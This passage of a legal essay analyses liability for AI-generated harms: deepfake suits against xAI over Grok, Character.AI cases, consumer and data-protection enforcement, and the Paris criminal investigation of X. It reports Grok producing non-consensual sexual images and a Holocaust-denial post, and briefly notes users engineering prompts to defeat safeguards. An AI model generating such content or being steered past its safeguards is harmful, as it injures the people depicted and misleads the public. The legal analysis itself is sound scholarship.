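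xAI wanted the case in northern Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. Eric Goldman, the law professor who wrote the commentary on *Bouck*, told KQED that this was "a form of judge shopping". The plaintiffs replied that xAI had not proved they agreed to the terms. One had opened his account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later revisions. The judge kept the case in California (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). He also let the plaintiffs remain anonymous, because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports. St. Clair has had less success in staying out of Texas. When Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) appeared in July, her petition to a federal appeals court was still pending.

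The young people's case began in March, when three Tennessee teenagers alleged that Grok had turned photographs of them into CSAM. Miller (2026) wrote in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the case might test how far Section 230 extends. The amended complaint also names Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. It alleges that the company released models trained on CSAM without adequate safeguards, and that others built nudification apps on them (Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm). Stability AI is less directly involved in producing the images than xAI, because other people run its models. A later proposed class action accuses xAI of using abusive output to train Grok further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiffs prove that, xAI will find it much harder to argue that Grok is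 a neutral tool.

Plaintiffs may be able to avoid the question of authorship. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a driver's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast. The claim concerned a dangerous product, so it did not treat Snap as the publisher of anyone's message. The people suing xAI could likewise argue that releasing an image editor without safeguards was negligent, regardless of who authored the pictures.

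xAI has meanwhile sued a user. In July it accused a South Carolina man of breaking its terms by using Grok to make CSAM, with prompts engineered to defeat the safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. The suit fits xAI's position that users bear the main responsibility. It would not settle the Section 230 question even if xAI won, because a user can break a contract with a company that is also partly responsible for the picture.

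### India's conditional safe harbour

An American host generally keeps its immunity even if it is careless, although the Take It Down Act now requires platforms to remove intimate images on request. India's safe harbour, in section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000, is conditional. It protects an intermediary from liability for "third party information". An intermediary that does more than provide access must not initiate the transmission, select who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. Every intermediary must also observe due diligence, as set out in government rules.

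@Grok's pictures seem to fail these conditions. A picture that Grok has altered is hardly third-party information, and "modify" closely describes what an image editor does to a photograph. X could answer that the user initiated the transmission by typing the request, but Grok still modified the photograph.

In its January notice, the IT ministry treated X as a careless intermediary and did not rely on this argument. It ordered X to remove unlawful material, review Grok's safeguards and report back within 72 hours, and warned that X could otherwise lose its protection under section 79. After an extension, X described its policies on misleading posts and non-consensual sexual images. Officials considered this inadequate and asked what X had taken down and how it would prevent a repetition. On 11 January Indian media quoted government sources as saying that X had admitted its mistake and promised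 to obey Indian law. It had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

That result was quick but small compared with the millions of images that @Grok had posted worldwide, though most of them probably had nothing to do with India. Deleting accounts also suits X's view that the users are to blame, but it does not change what the tool will do for other users.

The ministry's threat was less direct than it sounded, because safe harbour is a defence that a company raises when it is sued or prosecuted, and a court decides whether it applies. Even if the defence failed, a prosecutor would still have to prove every element of an offence such as publishing obscene material in electronic form. The threat works because a company with local staff does not want to risk prosecution. By threatening safe harbour, the ministry also left open whether X was the author of Grok's pictures,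 though India soon adopted specific rules on synthetic content.

X is unlikely to defeat such a notice by claiming free speech rights of its own. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected its challenge to a government system for ordering removals, and held that the constitutional guarantee of free speech protects only citizens, so X, as a foreign company, could not invoke it. American law does give companies free speech rights, and AI companies have started to rely on them.

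### Garcia and the speech defence

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had taken his own life after months of conversations on the app. The companies argued that the First Amendment protects what the characters said, so a court could not award damages for it. They did not base their defence on Section 230.

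Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes her. In her view, the companies had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She only declined to decide the point in the companies' favour before hearing any evidence, although people often describe this as a ruling that chatbot output is not speech. She allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design.

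The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case. They had 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

AEI's essay argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. If that is right, most injury claims, including negligence claims, would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the very demanding test for incitement to violence. The defence is less useful to a company whose product makes sexual pictures, because it does not cover obscenity or child pornography. It could matter more for Grok's milder pictures, such as one of a stranger in a bikini.

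### Denying authorship and claiming speech

A provider will have trouble combining a Section 230 defence with a free speech defence, because the first requires it to say that the content came from somebody else and the second requires it to say roughly the opposite. The Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's selection of posts can be its own expression. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, then relied on *Moody* in *Anderson v. TikTok* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. Judge Seeborg took a different view of Meta's algorithms in *Suddeth*. A chatbot's reply would be easier to treat as the provider's own speech than a recommendation, since the model also produces the words.

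Claiming authorship hurts the immunity defence more than denying authorship hurts the free speech defence. A company that calls a picture its own speech almost concedes that it is responsible "in part" for creating it, and that responsibility ends the immunity. A company that denies authorship weakens only its claim to be speaking. It can still argue that a law violates its users' rights, just as a bookseller can object to the censorship of books it did not write.

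xAI's challenge to a new Minnesota law shows how this works. The law forbids companies to let people use a tool that creates realistic nude pictures of identifiable individuals. xAI sued in July 2026, claiming that the law restricts too much speech. But its complaint described Grok's output as "images and videos that users create". In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state seized on those words and argued that xAI was therefore not speaking at all. It added that xAI could not stand in for its users, because it forbids them to nudify real people and has sued over it, so its interests are opposed to theirs.

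The second point is weaker than it looks. xAI also complains that the law might cover harmless pictures, such as shirtless men or two well-known politicians as sumo wrestlers (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)). A user who wants to make such satire shares the company's interest.

Minnesota's argument has a drawback too, because it could hurt the plaintiffs suing xAI in San José. To show that xAI has no speech of its own, the state wrote that Grok Imagine only helps users generate content. It cited *Dyroff*, in which the Ninth Circuit had granted Section 230 immunity because a website's tools were neutral. The San José plaintiffs need the court to find that xAI helped create the pictures. They are not bound by the state's argument, but xAI could quote much of that passage against them.

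The courts have not decided xAI's claim that Minnesota's AI nudification law violates the First Amendment. On 4 September the trial judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown irreparable harm (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended enforcement while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026).

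If providers lose Section 230 immunity for generated content, the First Amendment is likely to protect them less broadly, according to Brannon and Holmes (2024) in *Section 230*, an overview for Congress. It would not shield a provider from every defamation claim, for instance, because a person can recover damages for a false statement of fact if the speaker was sufficiently at fault. The accountant in the earlier example could then try to prove that the provider had been careless about a model it knew produced false statements.

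## What can consumer and data protection law reach that content law cannot?

Consumer and data protection law can apply to private chats, unshared pictures, and companies that insist their users are the authors, because it regulates how a business designs, describes and runs its service. A regulator does not have to prove that anyone published an output, or decide whether the user or the provider created it. Authorities in the United States, Brazil, Italy, Britain and Ireland have used these laws against AI companies. So far they have mostly obtained promises and small penalties, and an Italian court annulled the one large fine.

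### Unfair and deceptive

American consumer law mostly builds on two tests from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which many states have copied with variations. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A company can violate the federal Act without intending harm.

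The unfairness test fits quite well when a chatbot undresses a woman in her holiday photograph. She could have avoided the injury only by never posting a photograph, and an image editor is hardly less useful if it refuses to undress strangers. The injury is more open to argument, because American regulators have traditionally looked for financial loss or danger to health and have been cautious about emotional harm alone. She also has to be a consumer. She probably is one if she has an account on the network, but a woman whose picture someone copied from a company website may never have dealt with the network.

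Deception is harder to show in her case because she did not ask for the picture and probably never read anything the company wrote about its chatbot.

California's Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) covers unlawful business practices, so a government lawyer can sue over a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition.

### San Francisco and the nudification sites

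In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of the 16 most-visited nudification sites under section 17200. The suit also relied on state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, image-based abuse and child pornography, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The sites charged for their pictures, and one advertised itself as an alternative to "wasting time taking her out on dates".

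San Francisco's suit avoids a problem of proof that defeats most victims. City Attorney Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that it is almost impossible to determine which website generated a given picture. The city does not have to match pictures to websites, because it is suing over what the owners offer and sell. It still has to show that their business broke the other laws its claim relies on, so the case depends partly on content law.

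Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, agreed in May 2025 to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again. Richard Tang, who developed the Deepnude tool, first argued that Section 230 protected him and that the tool was protected speech, according to Particle's *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*. He later settled too. By February 2026, eleven of the original sites had shut down, at least in California. Chiu expected default judgments, which courts give when a defendant does not respond, against at least three other companies.

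### The states and Grok

State attorneys general began with letters. In a letter dated 16 January 2026, California's attorney general told xAI to stop creating sexual deepfakes and helping others create them. He cited section 17200 alongside criminal provisions and gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Later that month, 35 attorneys general jointly demanded in writing, among other things, that X users should control whether Grok can edit their content, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026). This control would protect the woman with the holiday photograph before anyone altered it.

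Baltimore sued X, xAI and their parent, SpaceX, on 24 March under the city's Consumer Protection Ordinance, according to *City of Baltimore Sues Over Grok AI’s Role* (2026) by DiCello Levitt, the law firm representing the city. Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual ‘Deepfakes’* (2026) reports that the city objects to xAI promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant. Suing under a local ordinance may be a weakness. Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland thinks cities often do better with state consumer law, according to Technical.ly.

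Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their state consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations, and the companies' profits from those violations (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Oregon also wants the profits from the tool (Nanguneri, 2026, *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X*).

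Virginia's main claim is that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. Its most specific evidence is that X announced limits in January on editing real people into revealing clothes, when users could still make such pictures with the standalone app and website. A court can compare the announcement with what the products did, without deciding who authored the pictures. X can answer that it meant the @Grok account. But a literally true statement can still mislead, and many readers would have thought that Grok had stopped undressing people.

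The states' broader complaint, that the companies sold Grok as safe, is harder to reconcile with the rest of Virginia's case. Virginia also says that xAI marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, and that its published instructions told the model to "assume good intent". Someone who had read that marketing would hardly expect strict filters. The marketing would help the state in an unfairness case, because it suggests that the company chose weak safeguards to attract users. But Virginia's Act mainly lists deceptive practices and has no general ban on unfair ones.

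SpaceX Super Intelligence, the renamed company that makes Grok, told Rankin that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that those people should face prosecution. The company made the same argument in Canada, but blaming users does not answer an accusation about the company's own statements.

### A conversation nobody else sees

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the service's human-like design and inadequate safeguards exposed minors to physical and mental harm, violating the state's consumer protection and privacy laws.

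Unlike Ofcom, Kentucky does not need to determine whether a user or the company wrote a particular character, because the company designed the app either way. The state must still connect the design to the harm, which may be difficult when a teenager had other troubles.

### A warning in Italian

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer protection, used consumer law against false chatbot answers. DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot company, had told users only that they were dealing with an AI system and that its replies were "for reference only", and had not translated this notice into Italian (GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*). The authority suspected an unfair commercial practice under Articles 20 to 22 of the Consumer Code, because users could not make an informed decision about relying on the chatbot for health, financial or legal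 questions (The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*). Although the service was free, the authority treated the choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision (PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*).

DeepSeek ended the case in December 2025 by offering commitments, which Article 27(7) allows the authority to accept without finding an infringement. It promised a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box, another for legal, medical and financial questions, and an Italian translation of its terms. It also promised to invest in reducing false answers, though it said current technology cannot prevent them entirely. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. None of the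 companies paid a fine, but they could face one if they break their promises.

The case also led to a dispute between two Italian regulators. The communications authority, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, declined to give an opinion because it thought the Act might cover DeepSeek. The competition authority replied that the web search feature behind this theory was optional, and that consumer law applied anyway. Switching off search can help a chatbot company avoid Britain's Online Safety Act, but it would not affect the duty to warn Italian users.

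A notice is a modest remedy, though, because it helps users doubt a false answer but does nothing for the person the answer accuses of a crime. It may even help the company defend itself if that person sues, as OpenAI's warnings did in the Walters defamation case.

### Brazil's joint demand

Brazil's federal prosecutors (MPF), consumer secretariat (Senacon) and data protection agency (ANPD) issued a joint recommendation to X over Grok on 20 January 2026, following a technical assessment by ANPD, according to CADE Project's *Brazilian authorities issue joint recommendation to X over Grok AI*. Each body set out its own legal authority, with Senacon citing the Consumer Defence Code of 1990 and two decrees. They gave X 30 days to introduce new procedures for finding and removing the sexual content and to remove the accounts that had produced it.

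The complaints behind the recommendation were more about X's failure to act than about particular pictures. A technical note published by the Brazilian government lists accusations that X had failed to build effective safeguards, ignored known risks and left abusive images in its AI training material. In February the authorities gave X five days to stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes or face fines and legal action, according to TRT World's *Brazil orders X to block Grok's sexualised deepfakes immediately*.

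A São Paulo appeals court ordered X to pay 30,000 reais (about $5,720) to a Brazilian woman whose likeness Grok had sexualised, though it cut the award from almost 57,000 reais. According to The Brazilian Report's *X convicted for AI-generated sexual images*, the judges reasoned that a platform that profits from such tools must bear the burden of misuse when it fails to protect people's privacy. Under that reasoning, a court does not need to decide who authored the images.

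### When a fake picture is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version Britain kept after leaving the EU cover any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Canada's definition is very similar. Under these laws the information does not have to be true, so a fake nude is covered if people can recognise the woman it appears to show.

The GDPR applies even before the fake exists, because the original photograph is personal data. A company processes the woman's data when its system reads her photograph, when the model produces the altered version and when an account posts it. Each step needs a legal basis, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that her interests do not override. The company could therefore break the law even if the user deletes the image without showing it to anyone.

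The GDPR exempts individuals who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, so a man who makes a fake nude and keeps it on his phone may fall outside the regulation. The exemption does not cover a company that processes the data to provide him with the tool, so the companies' argument that users bear the main responsibility is weak under data protection law.

Fabretti Moraes, in *The Grok case in Brazil*, also asks whether synthetic images are biometric data, which would usually bring stricter rules. Under the GDPR they usually are not, because a picture counts as biometric data only when someone uses special technical processing to identify a person from it. Grok keeps a face recognisable but does not process it to identify the person.

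### Britain and Ireland

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February 2026, the same day Ofcom set out the limits of its powers over standalone Grok. The ICO (2026) said it would examine whether the companies had processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful altered images. It is also asking whether they identified and reduced the risks beforehand, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI*.

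*X marks the spot*, a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls the ICO's investigation arguably the more straightforward of the two British investigations. That seems right, because xAI's duties under data protection law do not depend on whether its users can see one another's content. The ICO can also examine how xAI developed the model, but it does not appear to have announced an outcome. It has had more to show for its routine supervision. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten AI developers changed their data practices after that supervision.

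People can also sue under data protection law without waiting for the regulator. The Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI on 3 June for breaches of data protection law and misuse of private information, although it was users who had prompted Grok to make pictures of her in a bikini and a violent sexual video (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). She wants damages, an acknowledgement that what happened was unlawful, and an order requiring xAI to comply with British law.

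Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the EU's supervision of X under the GDPR because X's European company is based there. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry on 17 February under four articles of the GDPR. Article 5 sets out general principles, and Article 6 requires a legal basis. Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into the design of a service, and Article 35 requires them to assess high-risk processing in advance.

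Articles 25 and 35 suit an image generator best, because a company can break them before anyone types a prompt. X left Grok out of its risk reports under the Digital Services Act. If it also failed to carry out a data protection assessment of the picture editor, that might be the easiest breach to prove. But the maximum fine for breaking Article 25 or 35 is generally 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, half the maximum for breaking Article 5 or 6.

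### The Italian orders

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has been unusually quick to act against AI services. Its usual first step is an urgent order restricting a company's use of data about people in Italy. In February 2023 it issued one to Luka, the American owner of the companion chatbot Replika, mainly because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and in October of that year it issued an order to the British Virgin Islands company behind Clothoff, a nudification service. Because the Garante was regulating what the company did with photographs, it did not have to show that sharing any particular nude image was a crime.

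The Garante issued a similar order against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about a month while it made changes. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The violations included training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users properly, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

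OpenAI challenged that decision, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard the case on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court annulled both the fine and the campaign. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the judge ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

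Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when the Garante began investigating, but it set one up in Ireland in early 2024, before the Garante imposed the fine. A national regulator that is first to open an investigation may therefore lose its authority over the case before finishing it.

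Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the European record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count must exclude the Replika fine. It also gives little information about the urgent orders, which changed what companies did long before any court reviewed a penalty.

### Invented people and honest sellers

Data protection law does little when the person in a picture does not exist. A realistic sexual image of an invented child does not relate to an identifiable person, so the GDPR does not restrict making or sharing it, even though both are serious crimes in Britain. The user's account details and prompts are still personal data. A regulator could penalise the company for mishandling them, but that would not address the image.

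A consumer deception claim fails against a company that openly advertises an image generator with no filters, because its customers get what they were promised. A state would have to show that the product was unfair or broke some other law, which raises the same difficulties as obscenity and child protection law.

### Small penalties and distant defendants

Legislators set many consumer penalties with ordinary false advertising in mind. Briver paid $100,000, while the websites in the San Francisco case together had hundreds of millions of visits in a year. In Virginia, the total penalty will depend on what counts as one violation. At $2,500 per violation, the total would be $100,000 for 40 misleading statements if each statement counts once, or $100 million for 40,000 misled Virginians if each person counts separately.

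Taking the profits may be a better remedy, since the amount grows with the business. Virginia argues that limiting image generation to paying users in January "simply made that generation profitable". But people subscribe for other features too, so a court would have to estimate how much of the money came from sexual images.

Even a large penalty has little effect on a company that does not respond. *SF City Attorney files lawsuit against deepfake nude image generators* (Daily Journal, 2024) reports that only one of San Francisco's original defendants was in the United States. The city therefore also approached businesses that the sites depend on. Some domain registrars and registries, which sell and administer web addresses, helped to take sites down. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the city sent both companies cease-and-desist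 letters about 13 apps in their stores. Both are based in California, so they cannot easily ignore its courts.

DeepSeek's record in Italy suggests that foreign companies choose which orders to take seriously. At the start of 2025, the Garante restricted the use of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot (Garante, 2026). In December, the same companies promised the competition authority that they would add a notice in Italian, which is far easier than giving up a country's data. They evidently still had Italian users to warn.

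### Regulating speech through consumer law

The suits also face the objection that officials are using consumer law to control speech. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that legal experts warned the San Francisco case might provoke broader First Amendment challenges. The objection is weak against a claim of deception, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. If X misdescribed its safeguards, Virginia can penalise it for that without restricting any images.

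An unfairness claim is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because the state is telling a company what its product must refuse to produce. If the Constitution prevents a legislature from banning some kind of output, an attorney general should not be able to ban it by calling it an unfair business practice. The risk is greatest with political answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta suggesting that their chatbots might be deceiving consumers, because some had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Such a ranking is an opinion, and if an official can treat it as false advertising, he can do the same to almost any answer he dislikes.

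## When do cybercrime codes reach the company as well as the user?

Cybercrime codes apply to the company when prosecutors can prove that the people running it knew what they were helping users do. The user's guilt is usually much easier to prove, because the prompt shows what the user wanted. The Paris prosecutors investigating X and Grok must prove knowledge or intent for most of the offences on their list, and they have not yet brought anyone to trial. Virginia and Oregon, by contrast, can win their consumer suits without proving that anyone at X knew about a particular picture.

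### Three routes to guilt

A prosecutor can treat the user as the principal offender, and can treat the company as the user's accomplice or as the operator of an unlawful platform.

| Theory | What happened | What the accused knew or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| User as principal offender | The user made or shared an illegal picture | He meant to, and knew roughly what it would show |
| Company as accomplice | Somebody committed an offence and the company's help made it easier | It knew that it was helping with such an offence |
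| Company as operator of an unlawful platform | The company neglected certain duties and let users exchange illegal things | It knew that users were doing so |

Bossan's *La pluralité des modes de participation* reproduces, for law students, the two articles of the French Penal Code that govern complicity. An accomplice is someone who knowingly gives help that makes an offence easier to prepare or commit. Anyone who provokes an offence through a gift, promise, threat, order or abuse of authority, or who gives instructions for committing it, is also an accomplice. Accomplices face the same penalties as the principal offender.

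French courts can convict an accomplice only if someone committed the principal offence, but the police need not have found that person, so the anonymity of thousands of X users does not prevent a conviction for complicity. This makes xAI's usual defence risky in France. *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, interprets xAI's July suit against a user as an attempt to present the company as the supplier of a neutral tool. But if users committed crimes with Grok, the first condition for complicity is met, and the dispute moves to what the company knew.

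Complicity is harder to apply when the user meant no harm. If someone asks Grok an honest question about history and its reply denies the Holocaust, the user has committed no offence for the company to assist. Prosecutors would have to treat a person at the company as the principal offender, although nobody there chose the words.

### The person who typed the prompt

South Korea has punished users severely under an offence it created in 2020, before image generators reached the public. The offence covered editing or synthesising a sexual image of a person against their will, and at first prosecutors also had to prove that the maker intended to distribute it. In October 2024 a Seoul court sentenced a man surnamed Park to ten years in prison, and another surnamed Kang to four, for making and spreading sexual deepfakes of dozens of women, many of them graduates of Seoul National University.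 Their intent to distribute was not hard to prove, because they had shared the pictures on Telegram. An appeal court later reduced both sentences.

The same month, a Tokyo court convicted a man of a more typical cybercrime offence, dating from 2011, for using several chatbots to write a computer virus. The offence requires the maker to intend the program to run on other people's computers without good reason. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. He had hidden his purpose from the chatbots. That did not help him, but it would make it very hard to call the providers accomplices, because even a person reading his requests might not have recognised what they were for.

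A request to undress a woman in a photograph is different because anyone who reads it can see its purpose, but nobody read these requests on Grok.

Police in Seoul also opened a preliminary investigation in 2024 into whether Telegram had abetted deepfake crimes. A prosecutor can seek both to convict the user and to hold the company liable.

### The Paris investigation

The French case began in January 2025, when a member of parliament and a senior official separately reported the suspected use of X's algorithm for foreign interference, according to the Paris prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2025). In November 2025 prosecutors also began looking into Grok's posts about Auschwitz, one of which said that the gas chambers there were designed for disinfection against typhus, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026). Later posts from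 the account admitted the error. Prosecutors added the sexual deepfakes to the investigation in January 2026.

On 3 February the gendarmerie's cybercrime unit searched X's Paris offices, with Europol present. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April as the people who had managed the platform in fact and in law (Parquet de Paris (2026)). They also summoned employees as witnesses. DW reported that X denied any wrongdoing and called the search "politicized" and "abusive". Neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended the interviews.

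Prosecutors then opened a judicial investigation on 6 May, which put investigating judges in charge. Parquet de Paris (2026) lists nine groups of offences:

- complicity in possessing pornographic images of minors and in distributing them as an organised group
- distributing sexual montages or algorithm-generated content that reproduces a person's image or words without consent
- running an online platform to enable illicit transactions, as an organised group
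- denying crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok
- collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means
- processing personal data without securing it
- violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence
- fraudulently extracting data from a data processing system, as an organised group
- falsifying the operation of such a system, as an organised group

The February list did not include the offences concerning personal data and correspondence, and only its entry on images of minors mentions complicity. For the adult deepfakes, prosecutors appear to be accusing the companies themselves of distributing the pictures, which makes sense because xAI runs the account that posted them. The French parliament added that offence only in 2024, with generated content in mind. The basic version carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország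 nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

The prosecutors asked the judges to place X Corp., xAI, the holding company X.AI Holdings, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation. A judge grants this status on serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, well before any decision to hold a trial. If the suspects do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In late August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book about to be published (Noude, 2026, in *Elon Musk*). Neither a formal investigation of any of the suspects nor a warrant has become public since.

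The case against Yaccarino over the deepfakes looks much weaker than the case against Musk. She left in July 2025, a few months after @Grok began editing pictures and five months before the "Edit Image" button appeared.

### Did anyone want the scandal?

In March 2026 the Paris prosecutors told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that someone might have deliberately created the controversy over Grok's deepfakes to raise the value of X and xAI. They pointed to the stock market listing planned for June, after xAI's merger with the rocket company SpaceX. BNN Bloomberg's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026) cites a *Le Monde* report that prosecutors interpreted several of Musk's posts as incitements to make non-consensual images. The posts expressed delight at Grok's ability to undress people, and one showed Musk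 in a bikini.

Proof of such a plan would largely establish knowledge, because people who set out to cause a scandal know what they are causing. But the public evidence of one is weak. Grok's average daily app downloads were 72 per cent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December, but the free publicity would have raised them even if nobody had planned the scandal. The May list also contains no market offence.

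Musk's posts also fit the French rule on provocation poorly. A joke with emojis is not a gift, promise, threat or order, and is hardly an instruction. He presumably consented to the picture of himself. The posts are better evidence that he knew what people were using Grok for, which matters for the other form of complicity, knowing assistance.

### Knowledge when the system answers by itself

If no employee read a request, prosecutors cannot show that an employee knew about it. They have to find an earlier human act that helped the user, such as adding the editing button or keeping image editing switched on, and prove what the responsible people knew at that point. French law makes a company criminally liable for what its governing bodies or representatives do on its behalf, so a warning that reached only a junior engineer, or stayed in a log file, might not count as the company's knowledge.

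Quartz (2026) reports the allegation that Musk and X knew what people were producing with Grok. The timing helps the prosecutors' case, because most of the surge came after 28 December, the date the companies admit they learned of the sexual images, and X did not limit image generation to paying users until 9 January.

The companies can argue that they were already working on a fix, and that failing to stop something faster is an omission. French courts generally require an accomplice to have taken some action. That defence is stronger for a web host than for xAI, because xAI's system was generating a new picture each time.

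The hardest issue is how specific the knowledge must be. A company may know that its system produces illegal images every day without knowing about any one of them. A French ruling from 2021 helps the prosecutors. The cement company Lafarge was accused of financing armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep its Syrian factory open. France's highest criminal court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity does not have to share the killers' aims. It is enough that the accomplice knows they are committing or about to commit such crimes and makes the crimes easier to commit. Lafarge's commercial motive was no defence, so X could not escape liability just by showing that it only wanted more subscribers.

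But Lafarge was accused of paying a particular organisation that it knew to be murderous, while xAI offered the same tool to millions of people, most of whom did nothing criminal with it. The US Supreme Court gave great weight to that difference in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case brought by the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack. It held that Twitter had not aided the attack merely by knowing that the group used its service and failing to remove it. The decision does not bind a French judge, and Twitter had not written the group's messages. Still, the main danger of treating general knowledge as sufficient is that it would make every company with an image generator an accomplice, since they all know that a few users will get past their filters.

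A workable rule would have to require more than awareness of a risk. The company should know that a certain kind of offence is happening on a substantial scale, be able to stop helping, and decide to continue. The companies' behaviour between 28 December and 9 January might satisfy this rule. The general remark about child abuse material that Vergnolle quotes from X's risk report would not, because it could appear in any large network's report.

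### What a notice changes

If a company is notified about one picture and leaves it online, it can no longer claim ignorance, but deleting the picture resolves the matter without affecting the next request. A notice about a pattern is more useful against a generator. Once an authority has written that the tool is undressing women and that the safeguards don't work, the company knows what will probably happen if it leaves the tool unchanged.

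X and xAI received several such warnings in early January. The Malaysian regulator wrote to both companies, so neither can say that only the other knew. A French prosecutor could use these letters as evidence even though they came from abroad, because complicity depends on what the accused knew, regardless of who told them.

Repeated warnings also make innocent explanations less likely. A company may reasonably believe after one warning that its first repair worked, but that belief is hard to credit after a third warning about the same failure. A warning does not prove that the company wanted the result, however, and a company that responds with serious but imperfect safeguards should be in a much better position than one that replies with a link to its reporting form. In the Shanghai and Yuyao cases, prosecutors did not need warnings because the developers had deliberately removed the limits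 on sexual content.

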